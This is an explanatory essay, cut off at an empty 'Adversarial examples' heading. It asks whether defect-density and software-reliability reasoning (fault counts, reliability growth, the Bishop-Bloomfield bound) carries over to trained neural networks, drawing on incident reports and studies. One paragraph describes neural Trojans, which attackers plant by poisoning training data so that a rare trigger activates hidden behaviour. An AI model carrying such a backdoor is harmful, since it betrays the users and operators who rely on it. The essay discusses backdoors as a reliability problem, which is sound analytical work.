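# Whether defect-density reasoning carries over from written code to trained neural networks

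## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

Defect density is a measure of software quality: the number of known or estimated flaws in a program divided by the program's size, usually in thousands of lines of code (KLOC). Software engineers use it as part of a longer chain of reasoning, in which they count a program's flaws, remove them one by one, and infer from the record how reliable the program has become. They developed this reasoning for programs that people write line by line. The neural networks behind today's chatbots instead get their behaviour from training on data, and it is not obvious how much of the reasoning carries over to them. The answer matters for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, because some arguments about how hard alignment will be start from the defect rates of ordinary software.

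Suppose a firm pays a weekly bonus to anyone who works 40 hours or more. The programmer writing the payroll code types `hours > 40` instead of `hours >= 40`, so an employee who works exactly 40 hours gets no bonus. After the employee complains, a programmer finds the comparison and adds the missing character. From then on, everyone who works exactly 40 hours gets the bonus, and nobody else's pay changes.

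Suppose the same employee describes the rule to a chatbot, says they worked 40 hours, and asks whether they should get the bonus. The chatbot answers no. A programmer who searches the chatbot's code for the mistake will find no comparison with 40 and no mention of bonuses. The code multiplies and adds long lists of numbers, and every line may do what its author meant. The wrong answer comes from those numbers, which a training process set without anyone choosing them.

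### Faults, failures and how often they occur

Engineers distinguish failures from faults. A failure is an occasion on which a system does not do what it should, such as producing a wrong payslip. A fault, also called a defect or bug, is a flaw in the system that can cause failures and whose correction would stop them, such as a wrong comparison sign in the code. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, split a program's work into runs, each of which turns some inputs into some outputs. A failure has occurred if the outputs of a run do not meet the requirements, and preventing it next time requires changing the program's instructions.

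People usually see the failure first and work back to the fault, so *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) says a fault can be a cause that someone has only judged or hypothesised to exist. In the payroll program, the search ends at a line of code that anyone can read.

We judge whether an output is a failure by comparing it with the specification, the statement of required behaviour. The payroll program's specification for the bonus is a single sentence, but even that can be wrong. If it reads "more than 40 hours" and employees are contractually owed the bonus at 40, a program that follows the specification will underpay anyone who works exactly 40 hours. Avižienis and colleagues count this as a failure too and place the fault in the specification. They add that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from its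 consequences, and that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable".

One fault can cause many failures or none. If the faulty payroll program runs in an office where nine in ten employees record exactly 40 hours, 900 of every 1,000 payslips are wrong. If it runs in a hospital where the nurses work three or four 12-hour shifts a week, they record 36 or 48 hours and the bonus is always right, even though the program contains the same wrong character. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until an input activates it, and no input does so in the hospital.

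What differs between the office and the hospital is the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs a system meets in real use. A system's failure rate is the expected number of failures per input, or per unit of operating time, under a given operational profile. Write p(x) for the probability of input x, and let f(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. The failure rate per input is then

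failure rate = Σ p(x) · f(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. If the comparison sign is the program's only fault, the failure rate is 0.9 per payslip in the office and zero in the hospital. Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, calls the inputs on which a fault causes a failure the fault's "fail set". The harm a fault can do depends on how large this set is and on how often users happen to supply its members. A change in the operational profile can therefore raise or lower the failure rate while the code stays as it was.

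The payroll failure is easy to reproduce because any timesheet with 40 hours will trigger it. Avižienis and colleagues hold that most faults left in large, complex software are more elusive. They become active only under rare combinations of the program's internal state and external requests, so a programmer may struggle to reproduce the failure.

### Where a network's behaviour comes from

The code people write to make a neural network does not describe what the finished network will do. One part of the code specifies the architecture, which is the number of layers and the arithmetic each layer uses to turn the numbers it receives into numbers for the next. The connections between layers have adjustable strengths, called weights or parameters. Before training, the weights are random or nearly random, and the network's output is noise.

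Another part of the code is the training program, which needs data and a loss. The loss is a number that measures how bad an output is. For a language model, the kind of network that underlies a chatbot, the data are text and the task is to predict the next word (strictly the next token, which is a word or a piece of one). The model receives "Paris is the capital of" and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If "France" got a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6; if it got 0.5, the loss is about 0.7. The training program then calculates, for each weight, how the loss would respond to a tiny change in that weight, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

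new weight = old weight − (step size) × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight).

It then repeats this with the next batch of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this first stage of training exposes a large model to billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

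The written part can be short. In *microgpt* (2026), the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy fitted everything needed to train and run a small language model into 200 lines of Python. The code handles the data, defines the architecture, calculates the slopes, updates the weights, and runs the loops for training and use. Karpathy writes, "Everything else is just efficiency." Running the same 200 lines on a different set of documents produces a network that behaves differently.

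After the first stage, developers train the model further. They may continue with examples chosen for a particular purpose, or use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a scoring procedure rates the model's outputs, and the training program adjusts the weights to make highly rated outputs more likely. At this stage too, developers specify what gets a high score, and the resulting behaviour can surprise them.

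OpenAI had such a surprise with its GPT-5 series of models, which began to habitually mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1. Staff later noticed that a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". They traced the habit to a reinforcement learning reward meant to encourage the nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, this reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins above answers to the same problem that did not. The developers applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but as the habit grew there, it grew by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality.

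Nobody had written an instruction to mention goblins, so there was no line to delete. OpenAI dropped the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the developers added a written instruction to curb the habit when the model was used in Codex, the company's coding tool. A programmer who corrects the payroll program edits the code that runs, whereas OpenAI's staff changed how later models would be trained and worked around the habit in GPT-5.5 without editing the model itself.

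### The parts that are still ordinary code

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model from the system that people use. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and connections to other applications. Such systems may also include filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, and "scaffolding", the software that lets a model plan and act over many steps. People write this surrounding code, the training program and the program that carries out the network's arithmetic on the chips, or increasingly have AI write them. All of this code can contain faults in the same sense as the payroll example.

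Such faults can look to users like a decline in the model. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, 2026) traced complaints about the coding tool Claude Code to several causes, including a coding mistake. To save time and cost, engineers had added a feature meant to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Instead, the code cleared it on every later turn of that session, and users found Claude forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests all missed the fault, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The engineers took more than a week to find the cause. They fixed it on 10 April 2026, 15 days after release, without changing the model's weights.

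A similar episode occurred the year before. In August and early September 2025, three separate faults in the infrastructure that serves the Claude models intermittently lowered the quality of their answers (InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025).

System prompts, the written instructions given to a model, resemble code in some ways and trained weights in others. Another of the changes behind the 2026 complaints was a sentence telling the model to keep its final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. When Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, one of them showed a 3% drop in performance, and the engineers removed the sentence. As with the payroll program, a person could find the line and delete it. But its effect depended on how the weights responded to it, so no one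 could have learned that effect by reading the line.

### The reasoning in five steps

Some writers hold that none of the reasoning from software defects applies to AI, and others hold that most of it does. Separating the reasoning into steps makes it easier to see where they disagree, since a person can accept one step and reject the next.

1. The system contains discrete faults. One family of models that Lyu describes begins with a fixed number of them, present in the program before anyone starts to observe it.
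2. Their number scales with the size of the system. Lyu names size as the characteristic of code with the greatest effect on how many faults go into it. At five faults per thousand lines, a figure that Musa and Ackerman use for illustration, a component of 5,000 lines starts out with about 25.
3. The number of faults tells something about the failure rate. Each fault has a failure rate of its own, and Lyu adds these up to get the failure rate of the program.
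4. Engineers can remove faults one at a time. A failure leads them to the fault behind it, and they correct that fault and leave the rest of the program alone.
5. Removal makes the system steadily more reliable. Engineers call this reliability growth: the failure rate falls as they find faults in testing or use and correct them.

Lyu traces the statistical models behind this reasoning to the early 1970s, and one of his formulas holds most of it. Let λₐ be the failure rate of fault a. If the fault causes failures at random at that rate, the probability that it has caused none by time t is e^(−λₐt). Suppose also that engineers remove every fault the first time it causes a failure. The expected failure rate of the whole program at time t is then

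λ(t) = Σ λₐ · e^(−λₐt),

with one term for each fault the program had at the start. Take a program with two faults, one causing a failure every hour on average and the other one every hundred hours. Its failure rate begins at 1.01 per hour. After five hours of testing and repair the expected rate is about 0.016, because the frequent fault has almost certainly shown itself and gone, while the rare one is probably still there.

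The formula holds only if repairs introduce no new faults and failures from different faults are independent of one another. Lyu cites some evidence for independence from a 1979 study by Musa, which found no significant correlation in failure data from 15 software projects.

Musa and Ackerman give a worked example of how a test manager can use this reasoning. Testers had seen 98 failures in 11.03 hours of processor time. Musa and Ackerman fitted a simple model to that record, in which each correction lowers the failure rate by the same amount on average. The fitted failure rate fell from about 13 per hour to about 0.85, with a 95% confidence limit of 1.47. Under the model, the expected total was 105 failures, however long testing went on, so about seven were still to come.

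## What a count of faults tells us about failures in written code

Musa and Ackerman's test manager worked from a record of failures and running time. Defect density is easier to obtain. It is the number of faults in a program divided by its lines of code, and it can be compared with the figure for other programs. But users notice failures, not faults, so the count is useful only as far as it predicts how often the program will fail.

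### Published densities

Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality Control*, report that code still needs 10 to 30 fixes per thousand lines after its programmer has tested it. The figure is 2 to 5 if the programmer instead checks by logical argument that each unit meets its specification. Such arguments are part of Cleanroom engineering, a method Cobb and Mills advocate, in which programmers do not run the code they write. Separate testers run it on inputs drawn at random from the program's expected use.

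Testers found 3.4 failures per thousand lines in one commercial Cleanroom product of 80,000 lines. After deployment there were 0.1 per thousand lines, or about eight in all. None of the millions of people using the 63,000-line program in IBM's Wheelwriter typewriter had reported a failure in more than six years. Cobb and Mills picked these projects to make a case for their methods, so the figures are closer to careful teams' best results than to their usual ones.

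Defect counts also differ in whether they record fixes, failures or "errors". Cobb and Mills regard errors as the least precise of the three. If a programmer changes five places in the code because each seemed wrong, the record will show five errors. In a 12,000-line research project, testers recorded 36 failures and 20 logic errors, so the density is either 3.0 or 1.7 per thousand lines, depending on which you count.

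More recently, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, examined 20 open-source projects totalling 1.14 million lines. They identified 2,457 faults that were in the code on 1 January 2025 and that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months, or about 2.2 per thousand lines. The density ranges from 10.3 for sqlglot, which parses database queries, to 0.3 for Pygments, which colours program text for display. But sqlglot's maintainers made 2,848 changes to their code in those 18 months, while Pygments' maintainers made 165, so sqlglot's higher density may simply reflect the greater attention it got.

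### Use and effort

Derek Jones, a former compiler writer, dismisses most published densities. In *Fault density* (2017), a post on his blog Shape of Code, he says he knows of fewer than half a dozen reliable values and that the rest are "little better than reading tea-leafs". Densities are calculated from reported faults, and most faults go unreported. A program that nobody runs has a measured density of zero, which rises as more people run the same code on more kinds of input and hit more of its faults. Many reports are also not about faults. Jones cites a study of open-source projects in which 46% of reports were in the wrong category, such as requests for a new feature. Someone also has to decide whether to count faults in code that has since been deleted.

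The kind of use matters as well as the amount. Jones tested this in Shape of Code's *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026) with programs that AI coding agents had written to a single specification. Each program receives a set of radar points and decides whether a missile is approaching. The original test drew the points' coordinates evenly from −100 to 100. Jones instead drew them from distributions with a peak, which on average put the points closer together. With the code unchanged, the failure rate for three of the programs rose to as much as 3.9 times its earlier level, while the rate for a fourth, written in Python, fell.

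An earlier Shape of Code post compares fault reports with installations for 14,565 programs in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system. Reports grow roughly as the number of installations to the power 0.3, so a program with a thousand times as many installations has about eight times as many reports. But programs with equal numbers of installations differ enormously in their number of reports, so the curve is of little help in correcting a particular program's defect density for its popularity.

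Differences in testing effort can even reverse the meaning of a density. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, describe a study of two releases of a large commercial system with many hundreds of modules. Almost all the faults testers found before release were in modules that later showed almost none in operation. A likely reason is that testers had worked hard on those modules and cleared them of faults, while modules that looked clean had received little testing, but Fenton and Neil had no data on testing effort to check this. They conclude that a high density before release is more likely to indicate extensive testing than poor quality. The study also gives some support to the idea that faults scale with size, because a module's length predicted its number of faults reasonably well, though it predicted fault density very poorly.

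### How unequal faults are

Even a perfect count would leave out how often each fault causes a failure. The best-known evidence on this is a study by Ed Adams, *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984). By the account of Cobb and Mills, Adams went through several years of failure reports for nine of IBM's most widely used products and traced each failure to its origin. He grouped the faults by how long a user would have to run the product, on average, before the fault caused a failure. The averages over the nine products are these:

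| Average time to a failure (years of use) | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Dividing each group's share of the faults by its average time to a failure gives its relative failure rate, and the column shows each rate as a percentage of their total. A fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years of use, on average, can still come to light if 5,000 customers each run the product for a year. The nine products were very similar, with the group that causes failures least often making up between 31.2% and 34.3% of the faults in each.

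If a program has 1,000 faults in these proportions, a single user who runs it continuously will see about 8.4 failures a year. Removing all 616 faults in the two rarest groups cuts the defect density by more than 60%, but the failure rate only falls to 8.2 a year. If programmers instead remove the 14 faults in the two most frequent groups, the failure rate drops to 3.9 a year, though the density hardly changes. They could even remove 909 faults, starting with the rarest, and the program would still fail 85% as often as before.

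It matters a great deal which faults testers find. Cobb and Mills compare coverage testing with usage testing. In coverage testing, testers try to exercise every path through the code, and they are as likely to find a fault that rarely causes failures as one that often does. In usage testing, they draw inputs from the operational profile and tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. Cobb and Mills calculate from Adams's data that usage testing is 21 times as effective as coverage testing at lengthening the time between failures.

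### A bound that needs only the count and the amount of use

Nobody knows the failure rates of the faults still hidden in a program. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) shows how to calculate an upper bound on the program's failure rate without them. The bound depends only on how many faults the program had at the start and how long people have used it while fixing the faults that caused failures.

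The derivation starts from a single term of Lyu's formula for reliability growth, the expected contribution of one fault to the failure rate after a time T. It is the fault's own rate r multiplied by the probability that the fault is still in the program:

r · e^(−rT).

Bishop and Bloomfield ask which value of r makes this contribution as large as possible. A fault with a high rate has almost certainly shown itself already, and a fault with a very low rate adds little even if it is still there, so the worst case lies somewhere between. To find it, differentiate with respect to r:

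slope = e^(−rT) · (1 − rT).

The slope is zero when r = 1/T. The most harmful kind of fault is one that causes, on average, one failure in the time the program has been running so far. Putting r = 1/T back into the expression gives a contribution of

(1/T) · e^(−1) = 1/(eT), or about 0.37/T.

No fault can contribute more than this, whatever its rate. If the program started with N faults, its expected failure rate after time T is at most

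N/(eT).

With N = 1,000 faults and T = 1,000,000 hours, which could be a thousand copies running for a thousand hours each, the bound is 1,000 / (2.718 × 1,000,000), or about 0.00037 failures an hour. This is roughly one failure every 2,700 hours. If all 1,000 faults had the worst possible rate, about 368 of them would remain, give or take about 15, and the actual failure rate would be close to the bound.

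Real faults do not all have the worst possible rate, so the bound is usually pessimistic. For the program with Adams's mix of faults, after 50 years of use with every fault corrected at its first failure, the bound is 7.4 failures a year. Adding up the eight groups with Lyu's formula gives only about 1.5. By then the programmers have removed about 130 of the 1,000 faults, and those 130 accounted for more than four-fifths of the failures. Correcting faults as they cause failures is so effective because the faults that cause failures most often tend to be found first.

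The bound does give the count a definite use, but only together with T. If the estimate of N is ten times too low, the bound is ten times too low as well, and a count without any record of use yields no bound at all. The derivation also depends on four assumptions:

(a) Correcting one fault leaves the other faults as they were.

(b) The operational profile is stable, so each fault's failure rate stays the same over time.

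(c) Different faults cause failures on separate inputs, so the program's failure rate is the sum of the rates of its faults.

(d) Someone notices every failure and corrects the fault behind it straight away.

Bishop and Bloomfield made these assumptions for written code, and they may not hold for a trained network. Even for written code they hold only roughly. Assumption (a) fails when a correction introduces a new fault, and accounts differ on how often this happens. Cobb and Mills say that Adams traced most failures to earlier attempts at a fix. Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, take a smaller adjustment from the same study, a net removal of 0.85 faults per failure. They add that many developers rerun automated tests after each change, which exposes new faults in the parts already tested.

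Jones's radar experiment shows what can happen when assumption (b) fails. The faults stay the same but their rates change, so we can infer little about failures under the new profile from hours of use under the old one. Assumption (c) fails when one fault hides another. If the payroll program crashes on every timesheet with overtime, nobody will find out that it also calculates overtime pay wrongly until a programmer has fixed the crash.

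To adjust for (d), we multiply the bound by d, the average number of failures a fault causes before someone corrects it, which gives Nd/(eT). With five failures for each correction, the example above gives 0.0018 failures an hour instead of 0.00037. The adjustment works only if people eventually notice the failures, and some leave no trace that a user would recognise, such as a missing bonus that the employee did not know about.

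### Why large programs improve slowly

Measurements, beginning with those of Adams, suggest that the failure rate of a large program after t tests falls only as k/t, where k is a constant. At that rate, ten times as much testing makes the program only ten times as reliable. The failure rate of a program with only one or two faults falls exponentially, because each fault becomes exponentially less likely to survive as testing continues. Brady and colleagues set out to explain why large systems do much worse.

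A looser version of Bishop and Bloomfield's bound needs very little mathematics. If each failure leads to the removal of one fault, the number of faults removed so far is the failure rate added up over all the testing. Because the rate has been falling, this total is at least the current rate multiplied by t, and it cannot exceed N, the number of faults at the start. The current rate is therefore at most N/t, which is e times Bishop and Bloomfield's bound.

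To explain why large systems stay near such a limit, Brady and colleagues look at how the faults' rates are spread out. Let ρ(r) be the density of faults at rate r, meaning that ρ(r)·dr faults have rates between r and r + dr. Suppose that ρ(r) = k/r, so that there are about as many faults with rates between one in a thousand and one in a hundred as there are between one in a hundred and one in ten. Adding up the contributions of all the faults gives

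∫ r · (k/r) · e^(−rt) dr = k · ∫ e^(−rt) dr = k/t.

Once testers have run a program for time t, most of the remaining failures come from faults with failure rates near 1/t. By the time testers have removed those faults, t has grown, and rarer faults cause most of the remaining failures. This pattern continues because a big program has faults at every level of rarity.

If ρ(r) were exactly k/r, every row of Adams's table would have the same share of the faults. The two rarest rows come close, at 33.4% and 28.2%, but the shares shrink quickly as the faults become more frequent. Brady and colleagues also notice this change. The k/t law should therefore describe a program only after its most frequent faults are gone. In the example with 1,000 faults, the failure rate falls by a factor of less than three between 5 and 50 years of use, but by a factor of 11 between 500 and 5,000 years, which is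 close to what the law predicts.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report such slow growth in tests of a military-style command and control system. At the 40th failure, the system had run for a total of 6,380 time units, and its mean time to the next failure, estimated with a reliability model, was 289. At the 130th failure, the total running time was 74,364 and the estimated mean time to the next failure was 1,054. The total running time was nearly 12 times as long, but the estimated mean time to the next failure was less than four times as long. If each failure had a fault of its own, the testers had also found 90 more faults, so a manager who looked only at the number of corrections would have thought progress was steady.

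The constant k depends on how much of the input space the testers cover. Brady and colleagues say that a team usually reduces the failure rate quickly and then reaches diminishing returns, but that a different tester who takes over the "finished" program often soon finds important faults. The first team's measurements were correct for the inputs it used but did not extend to other testers' inputs.

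### The limits of testing

A team may prefer to measure the failure rate directly instead of counting faults. This works well when the required reliability is moderate, but it becomes impractical when failures must be extremely rare, as they must be in parts of an aircraft.

Littlewood and Strigini use the example of a requirement in civil aviation that there should be fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The figure sounds excessive, but for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years it still leaves about a one in ten chance of such a failure. Suppose that a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and that we had no prior opinion about its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini show that the probability of it running for a further time t without failing is

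t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, we would first have to watch the program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough for a system that has yet to enter service.

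An assessor can claim more by starting with a strong prior belief that the program is reliable, but the claim then rests mostly on that belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours after testing for only a thousand must essentially believe in the million hours before testing starts. They find little evidence that would justify such a belief. A good record with earlier products is weaker evidence than it seems, because software engineers have no accepted way to measure how similar two programs are.

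When a program fails and a programmer changes it, the earlier hours of testing were done on the old version. Most models rest on the assumption that the change was an improvement. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this cannot be taken for granted in a safety-critical system, since there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. They see no way to gain confidence in the changed program except to run it for a long time again.

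Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA came to a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They extrapolated from data on reliability growth to estimate how much testing a given reliability target would take. Bishop and Bloomfield report their estimate as about t/(1 − R), where R is the required probability of running for a time t without failure. If the probability of failure in any given hour must be no more than one in a billion, the program needs about a billion hours of testing.

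Bishop and Bloomfield's own bound does little to solve this problem. Even for a program with a single fault, it takes up to 370 million hours of use and correction to guarantee an expected rate of one failure in a billion hours. Counting faults works best for small programs that probably have none. If there is good reason to think that nine out of ten programs built in a certain way have no faults, and that the tenth has only one, then the probability that such a program runs without failure never drops below 90%, however long it runs.

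About 20 years after first making their argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) concluded in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that its main message still held. Faster and cheaper computers had made it feasible to simulate far more hours of testing. But as the number of hours grows, doubts about whether the simulation is faithful, and whether the procedure for judging outputs can be trusted, matter more. They also explained that the limit on how reliable a system can be shown to be depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. They rejected the common reading of their work that no system could ever be shown to fail less than once in 10,000 or 100,000 demands.

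### Estimating N when searches keep finding more

The bound N/(eT) replaces unknown failure rates with an estimate of N. That estimate is not easy to get, even with AI coding agents that can read a whole program in an afternoon and start afresh as often as one likes. Paina and colleagues gave agents based on ten different models the code of their 20 projects as it stood at the start of 2025 and asked for every fault they could find. To get more than a handful of reports, the researchers had to split the code into 740 batches and run a separate session on each.

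The agents reported thousands of faults but found few of the ones that maintainers later fixed. The best run found 20.8% of those fixed faults. At most 8.1% of the reports in any run matched one of them.

Most of the other reports were nevertheless correct. Paina and colleagues sampled 100 reports from each of nine models and passed them to a panel of AI judges, which had to demonstrate each fault by running the code on a realistic input. The judges confirmed 731 of the 900, rejected 130 and could not settle 39, so 85% of the reports they decided on were valid. The rate ranged from 64% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 95% for GPT-5.4.

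One of the researchers also graded 180 of these reports without seeing the judges' verdicts, and confirmed 103, rejected 34 and was unsure about 43. By this grading, between 57% and 81% of the 180 were valid, depending on how many of the unsure cases were real faults. Whenever the researcher and the judges reached opposite verdicts, the judges had accepted the report. The 85% is therefore probably somewhat too high, but most of the reports do seem to describe real faults.

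The agents also kept finding more faults. Paina and colleagues ran one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ten times over the same code. It had reported 5,689 distinct faults after five runs and 7,472 after ten. On average, only 57% of the faults reported in one run turned up in another given run. Some faults turned up in nearly every run and a great many in hardly any, much as some of Adams's faults troubled customers every year or two and others once in 5,000 years. Estimating the total from the overlap between runs therefore gives too low a figure if every fault is assumed to be equally easy to find. That estimate is 7,577, only about a hundred more than the ten runs found, yet the later runs were still adding more than 300 new reports each.

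A statistical model that allows for such differences fits the data well, but it implies that new reports would never run out. A program of fixed size has only finitely many faults, so if the reports really did continue without end, more and more of the new ones would have to be false. Further runs can therefore add false reports as well as bring the count closer to N, so someone has to check the new reports.

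Extrapolating from the maintainers' own fixes works no better. Paina and colleagues fitted three standard curves to the pace at which maintainers had fixed the old faults. When fitted to only the first half of the fixes, all three curves predicted the second half fairly well, with errors between 4% and 12%. But their estimates of how many faults the maintainers would fix if they carried on forever range from 13,030 to 747,859, and the highest comes from the curve that fits best. That is a range from about 12 faults per thousand lines to about 665, or two faults in every three lines. Paina and colleagues accept that their data do not set an upper limit. They rely only on forecasts for the next five to ten years, which range from about 5,200 to 9,400.

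The agents and the maintainers also find different kinds of fault. Wrong arithmetic or a wrong comparison, like the one in the payroll program, accounts for 18.5% of the agents' reports and 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Maintainers more often fix a missing case, where the program fails to handle some kind of input. Paina and colleagues suspect that people mostly find faults through failures they can see, whereas agents reading the code notice errors with subtler effects. At the maintainers' present pace, more than two-thirds of the valid faults the agents reported would stay in the code for at least another ten years. Many of these might belong in the upper rows of Adams's table, but Paina and colleagues did not measure how often each fault causes a failure.

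## What could count as a fault in a trained network

Four things in or around a trained network might count as faults, meaning flaws that can cause failures and whose correction would stop those failures.

| Candidate | Specification | Where it sits | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error in the training or serving code | What the engineers meant the code to do | In a line or a setting | Edit the code, and retrain if the error affected training |
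| An error in the data | What the examples should contain | In one example, or in the mix of examples | Change the data and retrain |
| A wrong setting of some weights | None for the weights, only for the outputs they lead to | In a group of weights | Change those weights |
| A systematic wrong behaviour | A requirement on a whole class of inputs | In the outputs; the cause may be unknown | Any change that ends the behaviour and does no harm elsewhere |

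### Errors in the code

Errors in serving code, which runs a finished network for its users, are ordinary faults, like the three that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in 2025. According to InfoQ, one was a routing error that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. Another was a misconfiguration on some servers that disrupted token generation. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some answers contained odd characters or broken code. The third fault was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. It disrupted the step that picks the most probable next tokens, and it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

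Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and requires each model to give answers of the same quality on all of them. Engineers can check this without knowing the right answer to any user's question. The weights and the architecture determine what the network should compute, and the serving code is faulty if it computes something else. If the weights lead to a foolish answer, correct serving code will deliver it on every chip. A count of faults in the serving code therefore gives no information about the quality of the weights.

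Such faults can still be hard to recognise. Anthropic's incident report *Model output quality* (2025) dates the start of one to 5 August, but the company opened the incident only in early September. Each fault had different symptoms on different chips, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause. InfoQ quotes a developer, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual parts of a program. Anthropic's main remedy was to evaluate the models' answers more often and more sensitively.

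Errors in training code are ordinary faults too. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova et al., 2020), an early attempt to sort them, has headings for the model, its inputs, the training process, GPU use and calls to software libraries. *A Defect Classification Framework for AI-Based Software Systems (AI-ODC)* (Alannsary, 2025) adapts an older scheme for classifying software defects and tries it on 42 bugs that developers using Keras, a neural-network library, had reported on GitHub. Two annotators put 18 under "Learning", 14 under "Thinking" and 2 under "Data", and judged the other 8 unrelated to AI.

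Of these 42 bugs, the 14 labeled "Thinking" are mistakes in the written description of the architecture, such as a missing layer or the wrong type of layer, not faults in the network's reasoning. The bugs under "Learning" are choices like an unsuitable loss function. None of the 42 is a wrong value in a trained weight. People typed all of them, so we can count them and divide by the number of lines.

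Even here the specification is sometimes vague. Twelve of the 42 are "suboptimal" choices of network structure, batch size (how many examples the program processes before it updates the weights) or number of passes through the data. Unlike `hours > 40`, a batch size of 32 counts as a defect only because another value would have given a better network.

Defect density applies directly to the code that trains a network, but it does not measure faults in the network itself. If Karpathy's 200-line program contains one wrong comparison, its density is five faults per thousand lines, regardless of the training documents. Correcting the comparison does not change an existing network. The developer has to train again, and the new network may differ from the old one in every weight.

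### Errors in the data

A picture of a dog labeled "cat" is an easy error to identify. Someone could count such errors in a dataset and divide by the number of examples. But one wrong label among thousands may not change any of the trained network's answers, in which case it causes no failure.

Data can also do harm when every item in it is correct. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an image classifier that tells castles from palaces by whether the sky is cloudy. A network could learn this from correctly labelled photographs if most of the castles were photographed under clouds. The developer would have to add pictures of castles in sunshine and palaces under clouds, because there is no wrong label to correct. Dunn and colleagues consider such unintended correlations very common in collected data, if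 not inevitable.

Deliberate sabotage comes closer to a fault in written code. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee, 2023) describes neural Trojans, which an attacker can plant by poisoning the training data. The attacker chooses both the wrong behaviour and the rare condition that activates it. Until that condition occurs, the network behaves normally, much as a fault in code can stay dormant until a particular input triggers it.

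### When a wrong answer reveals no fault

A single wrong payslip proves that the payroll program or its specification has a fault. Hashemifar and colleagues point out that a misclassification does not prove that a neural network has a fault, because nobody can guarantee that a network will classify everything correctly.

Some inputs are also ambiguous. Suppose that a certain smudged stroke in a collection of handwritten digits was meant as a 1 in 70% of cases and as a 7 in the other 30%. The best possible classifier always answers 1 and is wrong 30% of the time. Changing its answer to 7 would raise the error rate to 70%. If the classifier gives probabilities instead, the best it can do is 0.7 for a 1 and 0.3 for a 7, and its average loss on this stroke is then

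−0.7 · ln 0.7 − 0.3 · ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61,

which no amount of further training can reduce. The classifier will keep making mistakes, but since no correction would stop them, they do not come from a fault in the classifier.

Dunn and colleagues add that people train a network because they cannot state the right output for every input. Often the only firm requirement is a score, such as classifying 95% of test images correctly. A network that gets 500 out of 10,000 images wrong meets that requirement, and no single error violates it.

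Those who still want to speak of faults can reply that systematic errors differ from scattered ones. Two classifiers might each mislabel 5% of images of castles and palaces, one in scattered cases and the other on every palace under a cloudy sky and nowhere else. For the second classifier, we can predict the next failure and name the requirement it breaks, which is that the weather should not affect the answer. We can also hope that one fix will end all the failures, as with the payroll fault.

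Dunn and colleagues showed that testers can find such errors. They trained classifiers to rely on an irrelevant feature, then tested them with images from a generative network, which produces new pictures. By adjusting that network's inner workings, they could vary an object's shape, position, colour or texture. This exposed the planted faults, while existing methods, such as making small changes to individual pixels, missed them. The test can itself be wrong, because it assumes that an altered picture of a castle still shows a castle. Human judges agreed with the intended label for only about 80% of the generated images.

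A systematic error is a pattern of failures rather than their underlying cause, which is what "fault" refers to. Calling the pattern a fault assumes that similar failures have the same cause, which someone would have to check.

### Adversarial examples

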